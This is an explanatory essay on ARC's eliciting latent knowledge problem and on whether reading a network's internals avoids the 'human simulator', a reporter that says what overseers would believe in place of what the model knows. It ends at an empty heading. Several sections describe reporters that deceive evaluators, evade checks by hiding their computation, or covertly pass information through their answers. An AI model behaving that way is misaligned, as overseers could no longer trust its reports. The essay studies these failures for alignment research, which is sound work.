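# Can mechanistic interpretability avoid the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge?

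## What a trained reporter is, and how it can learn to say what people would believe

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. They worried that the obvious remedy, training the system to answer questions with people supplying the correct answers, may produce a system that reports whatever people would have believed anyway. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network computes its outputs, suggests reading the knowledge from the network's internals instead. Researchers disagree about whether this avoids the failure or only moves it to the step where someone interprets the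 internals.

### The vault

ARC's standard example is a vault full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would result. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, people (or a model of their ratings) rate the predicted footage, and the vault executes a sequence whose footage looks good.

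Some of those sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. In others, a thief swaps it for a fake, or somebody tampers with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond. The search can't distinguish these cases because it relies only on the footage, which looks equally good in all of them. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that, because a sufficiently clever plan may defeat all of them and the owner would have to keep adding sensors.

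The predictor's computation is a better place to look. To forecast the footage correctly when a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in that computation, and in this sense it "knows" about the theft. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but its informal test is roughly that some feature of the computation tracks the fact, and that the predictions are good because it does. If the owner could read that feature, she could check whether each plan would really leave the diamond in place and reject those that wouldn't, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

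### Two reporters with the same score

The straightforward way to find out what the predictor knows is to train a reporter, a second output on the same network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. Nobody can write reliable answers for the cases that matter, because those are the cases that fool people, so ARC's baseline method trains the reporter on easy ones. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering is blatant. People answer questions about what happened, and their answers (the human labels) become the training data. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

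Christiano and colleagues explore how this could fail by supposing that both the predictor and the human labeller reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The two graphs can have different variables. The human's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

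One reporter that training could find is the direct translator. It takes what the predictor has inferred and converts it into the human's variables, here by checking which points contain diamond and which human category those points fall under. Another is the human simulator. It ignores most of the predictor's inferences, takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from seeing them. The direct translator gives the answer a person *should* believe, and the human simulator gives the answer a person *would* believe. Here is how each answers the question "Where is the diamond?":

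| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| A thief takes it in plain view | gone | gone | gone |
| Clumsy tampering that the labeller spots | gone | gone | gone |
| A theft that the labeller misses | in the vault | gone | in the vault |
| Undetectable tampering, after training ends | no label | gone | in the vault |

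The reporters give the same answers in the top three rows. If the training set contains only rows like these, the reporters get the same loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce.

We can make this more exact. Every label is the answer that a person gives after seeing the footage and the actions. Suppose that a reporter loses one point for each training question on which it departs from the label. A perfect human simulator computes exactly what the person answers, so it loses nothing, whether or not the labels are true. The direct translator loses a point only where the person was wrong and the predictor was right. If there are *k* such labels, then

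loss(direct translator) − loss(human simulator) = *k*

With *k* = 0, the two reporters fit the data equally well, so the data give no reason to expect one over the other. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some functions (simpler ones, say) over others that fit equally well. With *k* = 1, as in the fourth row, the human simulator fits better because it copies the mistake, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the correct answer.

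It is less clear how much one labelling mistake matters in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem before ARC did, seems mostly to have worried about such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues put more weight on the fact that both reporters fit flawless labels equally well, so the baseline could find the human simulator even without errors. They also reason that a training method with a real bias towards the direct translator would tolerate some errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to teach the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. Developers could make the method tolerate more errors by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, or by relabelling the few examples that most favour the simulator.

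Some experimental evidence supports a margin of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work in which strong models trained on weaker models' faulty labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors. Harris and colleagues expect the errors that persist to be systematic ones. A labeller who always falls for the same trick makes errors of this type.

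The tie does not depend on Bayes nets. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version using causal graphs. In their example, an AI system reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind, then answers questions about the weather, such as whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. An agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true can do as well in training as one that reports its own beliefs, even if every evaluation is correct. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy that bases feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

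That theorem rules out only certainty, so training could still usually produce the honest agent. It also covers only strategies that depend on *behaviour*. It doesn't apply to methods that examine how the agent arrives at its answers, which is one reason to take interpretability seriously here.

Harris and colleagues describe the gap as "empirical rather than purely theoretical". They cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which internal signals predicted the truth of a statement even when the text was misleading. These studies are decent evidence that models have knowledge their outputs do not reliably express. They are weaker evidence for ARC's specific fear that a reporter would learn to simulate its labellers, since a model can have unexpressed knowledge without that happening.

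### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

ARC arrived at the human simulator through a kind of game, whose rules affect what counts as avoiding the problem. A "builder" proposes a training method. A "breaker" replies with a test case that specifies how a predictor might work inside and how people would label its footage. The builder says which reporter she hopes to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is incoherent or that her method would still find the good reporter. If she can't, she needs a new method.

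The vault story above is one round of this game, and the breaker wins it. In later rounds, the builder tries cleverer labels and penalties on bad reporters, and the breaker finds further counterexamples.

The breaker only has to show that a predictor could plausibly work the way he describes, not that it is likely to. Under this worst-case standard, a method fails if even one plausible kind of predictor defeats it. ARC also wants the method to add little to the computation needed to train the predictor.

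Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard on two grounds. First, a method that works on human-level systems may break soon afterwards, with little warning or time to replace it. Second, simple imagined cases let researchers test many ideas on paper, without waiting for experiments on systems that do not exist yet. They answer the objection that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets by saying it would be odd for a method to handle the messy case and fail on the tidy one. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. A method can fail this test and still work on every network that anybody trains, so people who accept the same counterexample may disagree about how much it should worry them.

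The breaker's one serious burden is to describe an *unambiguous* failure. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer about something concrete that people can easily grasp, and know that the answer is wrong. A model that correctly predicts every visible consequence of a theft while reporting that no theft occurred meets the last condition. A case where a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake meets all three, but one where someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because it is unclear whether the diamond in the vault is still the same one. ARC sets such borderline cases aside. It wants honest answers to straightforward questions, which it thinks may be enough for safety.

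### Reading the network instead

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the network's internals and, at least in principle, needs no trained reporter. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe its aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, including extracting latent knowledge.

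A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. A feature is, loosely, a property that those numbers represent, often as a direction in the space of possible activations, though Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field lacks a satisfying formal definition. Individual neurons are poor guides to features because one neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out part of the network's computation.

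A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built one without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. A probe can show that information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with causal interventions, in which they change an internal variable and observe how the output changes.

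Some of these tools don't avoid ARC's problem. If the vault's owner trains a probe on human answers to "Is the diamond there?", she has built a small reporter, and a translator and a simulator would still fit her training data equally well. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, the researcher instead breaks the network into components, forms hypotheses about what each one does, and tests them. The results can be surprising. For example, a small network trained to do modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock) had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

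Human language enters at the second step, when an analyst says what each internal variable stands for, such as the diamond's location or the picture on the screen. The analyst may be a person or an automated system. The result is an interpretation map, a rule that assigns human meanings to internal states. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of its ELK work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which an interpretation map also has to do.

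The proposal known as microscope AI depends heavily on that map. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his account of a leading interpretability researcher's thinking. People would train a predictive model, study what it has learned, and act on those insights themselves, instead of deploying the model to act in the world. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. An ordinary user wants its translations, whereas someone using it as a microscope would want access to all the linguistic knowledge it contains. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves, but he thought very strong interpretability was possible. He pictured it as reverse compilation, which turns a network into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the original. He also expected networks beyond roughly human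 level to use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

What people learn by inspecting a model's internals is only as reliable as their interpretation of them. They often cannot check that interpretation against their own beliefs, because they want to learn things they do not already know. Suppose an analyst labels a variable "the diamond is in the vault" when it really tracks whether someone watching the footage would think so. Users would then get their own beliefs back, and those beliefs would seem more credible because they came from inside the model.

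An analyst could reverse-engineer the predictor without training a reporter on human labels. There are three views on whether this would reveal what the direct translator would have said, rather than what the human simulator would say. The first is that it would, because without those labels nothing rewards imitating human beliefs, and a good enough account of the mechanism will show which variables track the world. The second is that the same failure returns, because the analyst must choose among competing interpretation maps and may choose the one that looks right to people. The third is that we could use a formal standard to judge explanations of a network's behaviour directly, so no analyst would have to decide what its parts mean.

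## Which counterexamples depend on training with human labels

Each of ARC's counterexamples describes a training run in which gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss) could produce a bad reporter. An analyst who reverse-engineers the predictor doesn't carry out that training run, so some of the counterexamples may not apply to her. We can find out which by removing the reporter, the human labels and the loss from each one and checking whether it is still hard to tell where the diamond is.

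The original human simulator is easy to avoid, since nothing favours it when there are no human answers to match. Most of the later counterexamples depend on more than matching human answers.

### Better labels

The builder first responds to the human simulator by improving the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer watching the footage, and then writes the labels herself. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

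The breaker answers with a reporter that makes better inferences within the human's model of the world. It checks the predicted footage for as many of the hundred vulnerabilities as it can, so it finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. If it misses the operator's trick, that is because the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. The two reporters give different answers only after training, when the vault's AI exploits something that the human model lacks entirely. ARC's example is a fact about transistors that makes it possible to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

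This counterexample doesn't apply without human labels, because it relies on two reporters earning the same score, and an analyst does not choose her interpretation by that score. She may still not understand the physics, so if she finds a variable in the network that tracks the state of those transistors, she may have no idea why it matters.

The builder next proposes to reduce that ignorance by having AI assistants help people learn what the predictor knows. The better-informed people would then operate the vault and write the labels. ARC assumes, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the network's predictions, whereas people extend their knowledge by steps they can follow, so there is no reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge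 with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues compare a stronger successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, with a model that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might take far more computation to train.

People might reach ARC's limit on extra computation before they understood everything the predictor had learned. A reporter could then fit every label by simulating these better-informed people and still miss tampering that they don't understand. Christiano and colleagues concede that a builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they did not see how to show this.

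Only the last step of this counterexample needs labels. Without a reporter, the predictor may still contain knowledge that takes more work to explain than it took to acquire, and an analyst would have to do that work too. Unlike the assistants, she can inspect the finished network instead of rediscovering what is in it. ARC compares her position to ours if aliens gave us the code of a simulation we live in, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer to turn it into video. Working out the rules from inside might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few years. This is an intuition about one imagined case. ARC wanted a description of how people would recognise the correct match for *any* predictor, and it did not have one.

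### Missing concepts

The builder then tries to give people the efficiency of gradient descent. In imitative generalization, an algorithm searches for the change to people's model that would let them predict the footage best. People adopt the change and use the improved model to write labels. The breaker points out that the best model may contain no variables for diamonds or robbers. It might also keep variables with those names but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the footage very well but be unable to label anything except the footage.

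This is ontology mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues describe several forms of it. An AI might represent the world as atoms rather than solid objects, although they doubt that such a clean difference in physics is likely. It might predict social trends from principles that don't refer to individuals' beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither more nor less detailed than ours and may not resemble concepts at all. They cite large language models, in which researchers in 2021 could recognise some of the computation but couldn't make sense of much of the rest.

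Removing the reporter doesn't help here, because the mismatch is between the predictor's concepts and those of its human readers. Human labels are involved only in that people can no longer write them. Christiano and colleagues remark that the mismatch leaves the builder where they started, with a network that predicts well but no clear way to use it to answer questions about diamonds. A mechanistic interpretability researcher starts from the same position. Developers could try to train the predictor to use familiar concepts, but ARC requires it to predict about as well as it would have otherwise, and a predictor confined to human concepts may not.

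A new gap can also appear with each input. While making a single forecast, a predictor might train a small model of the particular objects in front of the camera. Some of its knowledge would then be in a model that did not exist when the analyst mapped the predictor, so she would need a new translation each time. ARC postponed this case. It was unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, partly because it could not tell how hard predictors of this kind would be to handle.

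### Penalties on complexity and time

If better labels cannot separate the two reporters, the builder can add a penalty, known as a regularizer. Training then minimises

loss on human answers + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder therefore needs some property that a human simulator always has more of.

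Penalizing complexity may not favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. The approach has some appeal because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, could widen this gap. But suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues don't find this example realistic, but they think other differences in abstraction could have the same effect.

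A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. The simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to find an answer. If inference in the human model takes a fixed amount of time, the translator will be slower than the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

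ARC was less certain of this failure than of the complexity penalty's failure. Real inference is often very hard, and well-chosen training questions might give the translator a lasting speed advantage. They would have to be questions that the predictor has solved but the simulator could not solve quickly. Asking about the contents of an encrypted message, for example, would not work, because neither could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues left the search for such a data set open.

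### The Game of Life

ARC works through the comparison in a toy world, John Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead.

The people in ARC's example see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 grid, and they explain these counts by positing objects. An object of type D (a glider, in Game of Life terms) adds five to the count and moves diagonally. An object of type E adds thirteen and moves horizontally or vertically. Two other categories, Active and Stable, cover anything that people find confusing. Objects that collide become Active, and an Active region emits a D on 2% of steps.

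The predictor tracks cells. It gives a probability to every history of the grid that obeys the rules, discards the histories that don't fit the observed counts, and rescales the rest. People reason in the same way about histories of objects. Now suppose that someone asks for the probability that there is a D at a certain place and time. The reporters calculate it as follows:

direct translator: Σ P_AI(*h*), over the cell histories *h* that contain the D pattern there and then

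human simulator: Σ P_AI(*h*) × P_human(D there and then | counts in *h*), over all cell histories *h*

If another arrangement of cells produces the same counts as a D, the simulator reports a D because a person would, but the translator checks the cells and does not report one.

Which reporter is more complex? The translator needs a function that converts each object into its cell pattern, and this function has to store the pattern. If a pattern has *n* cells, the entry for it is about *n* units long. The simulator needs no patterns. It needs the human model, which records how each object moves, what it decays into and how often it appears. A spaceship with a million cells still gets a single row in that model, so the model grows more slowly than the patterns do. With *k* kinds of object,

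length of direct translator ≈ *k* × *n* + a constant

length of human simulator ≈ *k* × *g*(*n*) + another constant, where *g*(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*

However large the simulator's constant is, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator once the patterns are large enough. In a made-up example with five kinds of object, each stored cell takes one unit, and the human model takes 1,000 units plus one for every digit in each object's size. With 13-cell objects, the translator needs 65 units and the simulator 1,010. With 1,000-cell objects, the translator needs 5,000 and the simulator 1,020. The two need the same number of units at just over 200 cells.

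The argument about computation time is similar. The translator finds a D by comparing every cell of the pattern with the grid, which takes time proportional to *n*. ARC assumes that people who live among larger objects also make coarser observations, so their inference time grows more slowly than the translator's.

Both growth rates are assumptions about this imagined world. For example, a huge pattern that repeats a single tile has a much shorter description than a list of its cells, so the translator would not grow in proportion to *n* for such patterns. The breaker only needs large, irregular patterns to be possible, which the worst-case standard allows him to assume.

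We can treat the function that converts objects into patterns as a small interpretation map. It can be written without human answers, and its length depends on what the objects are made of. An analyst who wants to find a D among the cells needs the same function as the direct translator. Training with a complexity penalty selects the simulator over the translator if the translator is even one unit longer. The analyst is not comparing the two, so she fails only if the map is too long for her to find, check or use.

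### Penalties on late variables and on generic reporters

The builder also penalises each reporter for its own computation plus all the computation that goes into the predictor variables it reads. This is meant to favour a direct translator, which can read early variables, such as the ones for the diamond itself. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last in the predictor's computation, or furthest "downstream". Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and long afterwards the screen rips on camera. The translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed the rip, which determines what a person will believe.

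The breaker's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first. The camera will now show a diamond whatever happens, and the thief will go ahead only if nobody can detect the theft. At this point in the computation, the diamond may or may not be stolen, but people will think it is safe either way. A reporter can save time by answering "in the vault" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps on the labelled examples, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

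The shortcut helps in training only because the labels record what people believe, so it offers no advantage without them. But in this example the belief is determined before the fact, so analysts can't safely assume that variables early in a computation describe the world and that variables about human belief come later.

The builder next proposes penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish if those variables stood for something else. A simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The breaker responds with a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsensical answers if not. It avoids the penalty because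 it works with only that predictor. To make the check, it must store a description of the predictor, but that description can be short even when the predictor is enormous. For example, the Game of Life has only three rules, however many cells it has. A realistic predictor would also need a complicated description of the world's starting state, including its people, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the question is not completely settled.

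Here too, the bad reporter exists only because a scoring rule rewards it. An analyst has no reason to construct such a thing. (ARC's last penalty, on suspicious correlations between answers to different questions, fails by an argument that Christiano and colleagues call far from watertight.)

So far, the simulator has had its own model of people. ARC also considers a version in which the reporter uses the predictor's model of people, since a system that predicts events around a vault must already predict what people do. ARC sets this version aside because the failure doesn't require it, but it matters more to an analyst than the version ARC chose. Deleting the reporter leaves the predictor's model of people in place, so the analyst could still mistake a variable that represents what people believe about the diamond for one that represents the diamond itself.

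### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, said that ARC could describe a situation in which each strategy it had thought of would fail, and that such situations might or might not arise in practice. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards from a first round of 30 proposals by 25 people. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC eventually received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then found new counterexamples to the winners, often by making a further pessimistic assumption. It grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexample that defeated them.

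Many of these counterexamples share a premise, which is that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly. Given that premise, the breaker takes a human simulator and modifies it just enough to pass the new test. The modified simulator still wins whenever

cost(simulator) + cost(modification) < cost(direct translator)

Some proposals reward reporters whose answers vary between situations that look the same on camera. A simulator can pass by using the predictor's internal state to choose at random among the explanations that a person would find consistent with the footage. Other proposals hide part of the footage from the reporter, but a simulator can still give the best answer its uncertainty allows. Other entrants proposed training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate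 to an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the series, and a good enough plan would still fool that evaluator. In several other counterexamples, reporters do well on tests meant to expose them by concealing what they compute or covertly passing information through their answers.

All of these counterexamples depend on a loss that human answers help to determine. A few entrants tried to take human judgement out of the labels by training reporters in simulated worlds, where developers can look up the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that sufficiently realistic simulations are prohibitively hard to build, and that a reporter might translate directly in simulation but not in reality. Neither problem has much to do with what people believe.

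Other families of proposals fail because of how a predictor might organise its knowledge, and these are more relevant to interpretability. One such proposal is to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly between inputs on which the predictor's activations are close together. In the motivating example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking a second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, and no viewer could notice it. A direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "in the vault", so the penalty could tell them apart. But activations that are close together need not describe similar worlds. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the equivalent of "not"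 greatly changes what the activations describe while barely changing the activations themselves.

Some entrants wanted to restrict each answer to a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables. Others proposed causal interventions. The developer changes the predictor's state until the reporter's answer changes, reruns the later computation, and asks people whether the new answers are consistent with each other. Both ideas work best if each fact is stored in a fixed place. A predictor might instead keep a running list of claims in an internal language, where each claim's position depends on the order in which the predictor derived them. An analyst who intervenes on a network has the same problem, because she has to know which variables to change.

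A final group of entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually improving predictors, so that each reporter needs only a small update. The breaker imagines a predictor that starts to combine two ways of predicting, such as tracking cells and tracking gliders. The translator then suddenly needs a second dictionary, and it may be easier to add a simulator for the new part instead. An analyst would have no reason to use the simulator, but she would still need the second dictionary.

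### What a label-free method escapes and what it inherits

The table sorts the counterexamples by what is left after we delete the reporter, the labels and the loss.

| Group | Counterexample | What is left for an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a loss computed from human answers | The original human simulator | Nothing, unless she mistakes the predictor's own model of people for its model of the world |
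| | Better inference in the human's model | Her ignorance of some of the physics |
| | Late variables: answering from what people will believe | A warning about reading too much into a variable's position |
| | Many predictors: a simulator that checks its predictor | Nothing |
| | Contest entries: simulators modified to pass a test | Nothing |
| About cost | Gradient descent is more efficient than science | The price of explaining what the predictor has learned |
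| | Complexity penalty: the translator can be longer | The length of the interpretation map |
| | Time penalty: the translator can be slower | The time it takes to apply the map |
| About mismatched concepts | Ontology mismatch | The whole task of translation |
| | Facts without a fixed place | A new search for each input |
| | Several ways of predicting in one network | A map for each |
| | A predictor that trains models of its own | A map for each inner model |

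A method that uses no human labels avoids the first group of counterexamples, which makes up a large part of the literature. The most common premise in the ELK contest is that a human simulator is simpler than a direct translator or needs less computation. That difference matters only when something has to select between the two on those grounds. An analyst can choose the translator anyway if she has the resources to handle the extra complexity or computation.

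An interpretability researcher still faces the other two groups of counterexamples. These give reasons why there may be no upper limit on how much work a network takes to translate or how foreign its concepts are, but they don't estimate either for a real network. Anyone who rejects the worst-case standard can therefore treat both as open empirical questions. Training a reporter and reading the network both require a translation, and neither approach guarantees that it will be short.

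Avoiding the first group of counterexamples also depends on how the analyst chooses an interpretation map. If she considers several and picks the simplest one whose answers look right to her, she is minimising a loss on human answers plus a penalty on complexity, and the human simulator is again a candidate.

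## The view that reading the mechanism avoids the failure

To predict the footage, the predictor has to infer what the thief did, so it may contain an answer to "Where is the diamond?" before anyone trains a reporter. In the simplest case that Christiano and colleagues imagine, an analyst finds one neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room. She can then look at that neuron instead of training a reporter, which they describe as "reading off" what the network knows. People who favour this approach think the human simulator results from the training she skipped.

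### Olah's programme

This hope predates ARC's 2021 report on ELK. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers inspect what a system has learned before deploying it, and if they find a dangerous proxy for what they wanted, discard it and train another. The second is designing systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, and the third is giving a model feedback on its reasoning as well as its outputs. The last is microscope AI, where people study a model to learn what it knows. Extracting knowledge was therefore not Olah's main hope, but all four uses need a correct account of what a network's parts do.

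Olah commented under the post that it described his views fairly accurately, and he has pursued the same research programme since. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview recorded while he was at the AI company Anthropic, he says that if an alien organism with the abilities of neural networks landed on Earth, everybody would be rushing to find out how it worked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits him as one of the first people to make a truly systematic attempt to open the black box and understand all its pieces.

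Understanding *all* the pieces of a network matters for ELK, because an analyst who has explained only some of them may have found the part that models what people believe and missed the part that models the diamond.

### No reward for agreeing with people

A trained reporter scores better by matching human answers, whereas the predictor is scored on forecasting footage and has a variable for the diamond only if that variable improves its forecasts. If training replaced this variable with one for what people believe about the diamond, the forecasts would go wrong whenever that belief was false and the camera later showed the truth, as when a thief's fake screen rips. Training would then push the network back towards tracking the diamond.

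A commenter, Gurkenglas, made a similar point in the discussion under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. An oracle, a system built to answer questions, needs some incentive to give useful answers. A microscope builds a model of a situation it is shown, and people then extract that model. Olah wrote that this description matched his own reasons for thinking microscopes safer. Another commenter objected that a microscope has to be trained on something too. That is true, but the training data matters here, because the accuracy of footage doesn't depend on whether it agrees with the person watching it.

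This argument works only for facts that affect the footage. If a theft has no visible consequences, the predictor can predict the footage just as well without representing the theft. ARC's clearest cases meet this condition, because the predictor gets the footage right partly by tracking the theft or the tampering.

The argument also doesn't show that an analyst will choose the right variable. The lack of human labels protects the diamond variable from corruption, but the predictor probably also has a variable for what people believe, and the analyst still has to tell the two apart.

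### The simulator's visible parts

An analyst may be able to distinguish what the network knows from its model of what a human would believe by how the network computes each. A human simulator has to read the predicted footage, which Christiano and colleagues call "pretty suspicious", and then work out how a person would interpret it. They also suggest that if an analyst might have found a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond" by mistake, she might rule this out by looking at the neuron's relationships to other neurons. A neuron for what the human thinks should take its input from whatever represents the camera's view and feed into predictions of what people say and do.

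The example of the thief who tampers first shows that a network can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. An analyst therefore can't rely on a variable's position alone and has to trace what the variable depends on.

ARC's report develops this into the approach to ELK that its researchers were most excited about, though they admitted it was vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. Both reporters' answers will fit this expectation, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor itself links the two facts. A very simple network might have one neuron for the diamond at ten minutes, another for the diamond at eleven, and a large weight between them. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

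To turn this difference into evidence, Christiano and colleagues consider the hypothesis *H* that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. An analyst who discovers why a reporter's answers are consistent would then ask how large this ratio is:

P(finding that reason | *H*) / P(finding that reason | a random reporter)

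If *H* began at odds of one to a million, a likelihood ratio well above a million would make it probable. Finding a direct link between two neurons might raise the ratio a good deal, but a search for coherent stories would raise it very little, because it produces consistent answers whether or not *H* is true. Nobody has said how to calculate either probability in the ratio for a real network, so for now this is a way of thinking about the evidence, not a test anyone can run.

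### Changing a variable to see what it does

Causal interventions offer a more practical test. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put up a fake screen, which the predictor predicts will rip an hour later. An analyst has found two variables that might represent the diamond. She changes the first from "gone" to "present", and the predicted footage stays the same until the screen rips, when it shows a diamond on the pedestal instead of an empty space. She then restores the first variable and changes the second from "in the vault" to "gone". The predictor now predicts that the owner will call the police, but the pedestal behind the screen is still empty. Whatever the analyst had guessed beforehand, the first variable behaves like the diamond's location and the second like somebody's belief about it.

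Tests like this can show that a natural interpretation is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape. Someone who saw a variable respond to photographs of fish would probably label it "fish", and would discover the mistake by editing out the fingers.

Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering with methods that start with a human concept and look for a matching part of the network. Such methods can find only what somebody thought to look for. Reverse engineering can also find mechanisms that analysts did not anticipate, such as the Fourier method that a network learned for modular addition.

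A stricter version of the test applies to a whole network. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, wrote in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that for an interpretation to be faithful, people should be able to replace the original network with the interpretable version without affecting its final accuracy. He allowed rounding weights and removing those that make no difference, but he was not interested in approximations.

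This test doesn't depend on any human opinion about the diamond, but it also doesn't check whether the labels are right. If an analyst swapped the labels "diamond" and "belief about the diamond" throughout her replacement network, the network would compute the same numbers and still pass. She has to get the labels from experiments like the one with the ripping screen, and she can design those only if she already knows how diamonds and beliefs about them differ in their effects.

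### Recognising the right map

Christiano and colleagues thought that people might quickly recognise a correct interpretation once they had it. In their story about aliens who give us the code of our own universe, the match between the code and everyday objects might "click into place". Elsewhere in their report, they give part of the reason. Suppose the predictor models the world in terms of quarks, and all we can say about a diamond is that it is a rare configuration of them, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. Those few facts may be enough to single out one function of the quark variables. We can then check that function against everything else we know about diamonds.

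This makes it unlikely that a map would seem right by accident. If a random wrong map had a one in ten chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, only one such map in a million would pass six checks. This calculation doesn't apply to the human simulator, because it gives the answers people expect. It passes any check that compares answers with those expectations, so adding more checks of that kind doesn't help. The analyst needs a check on which the translator and the simulator give different results.

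### ARC's correlation example

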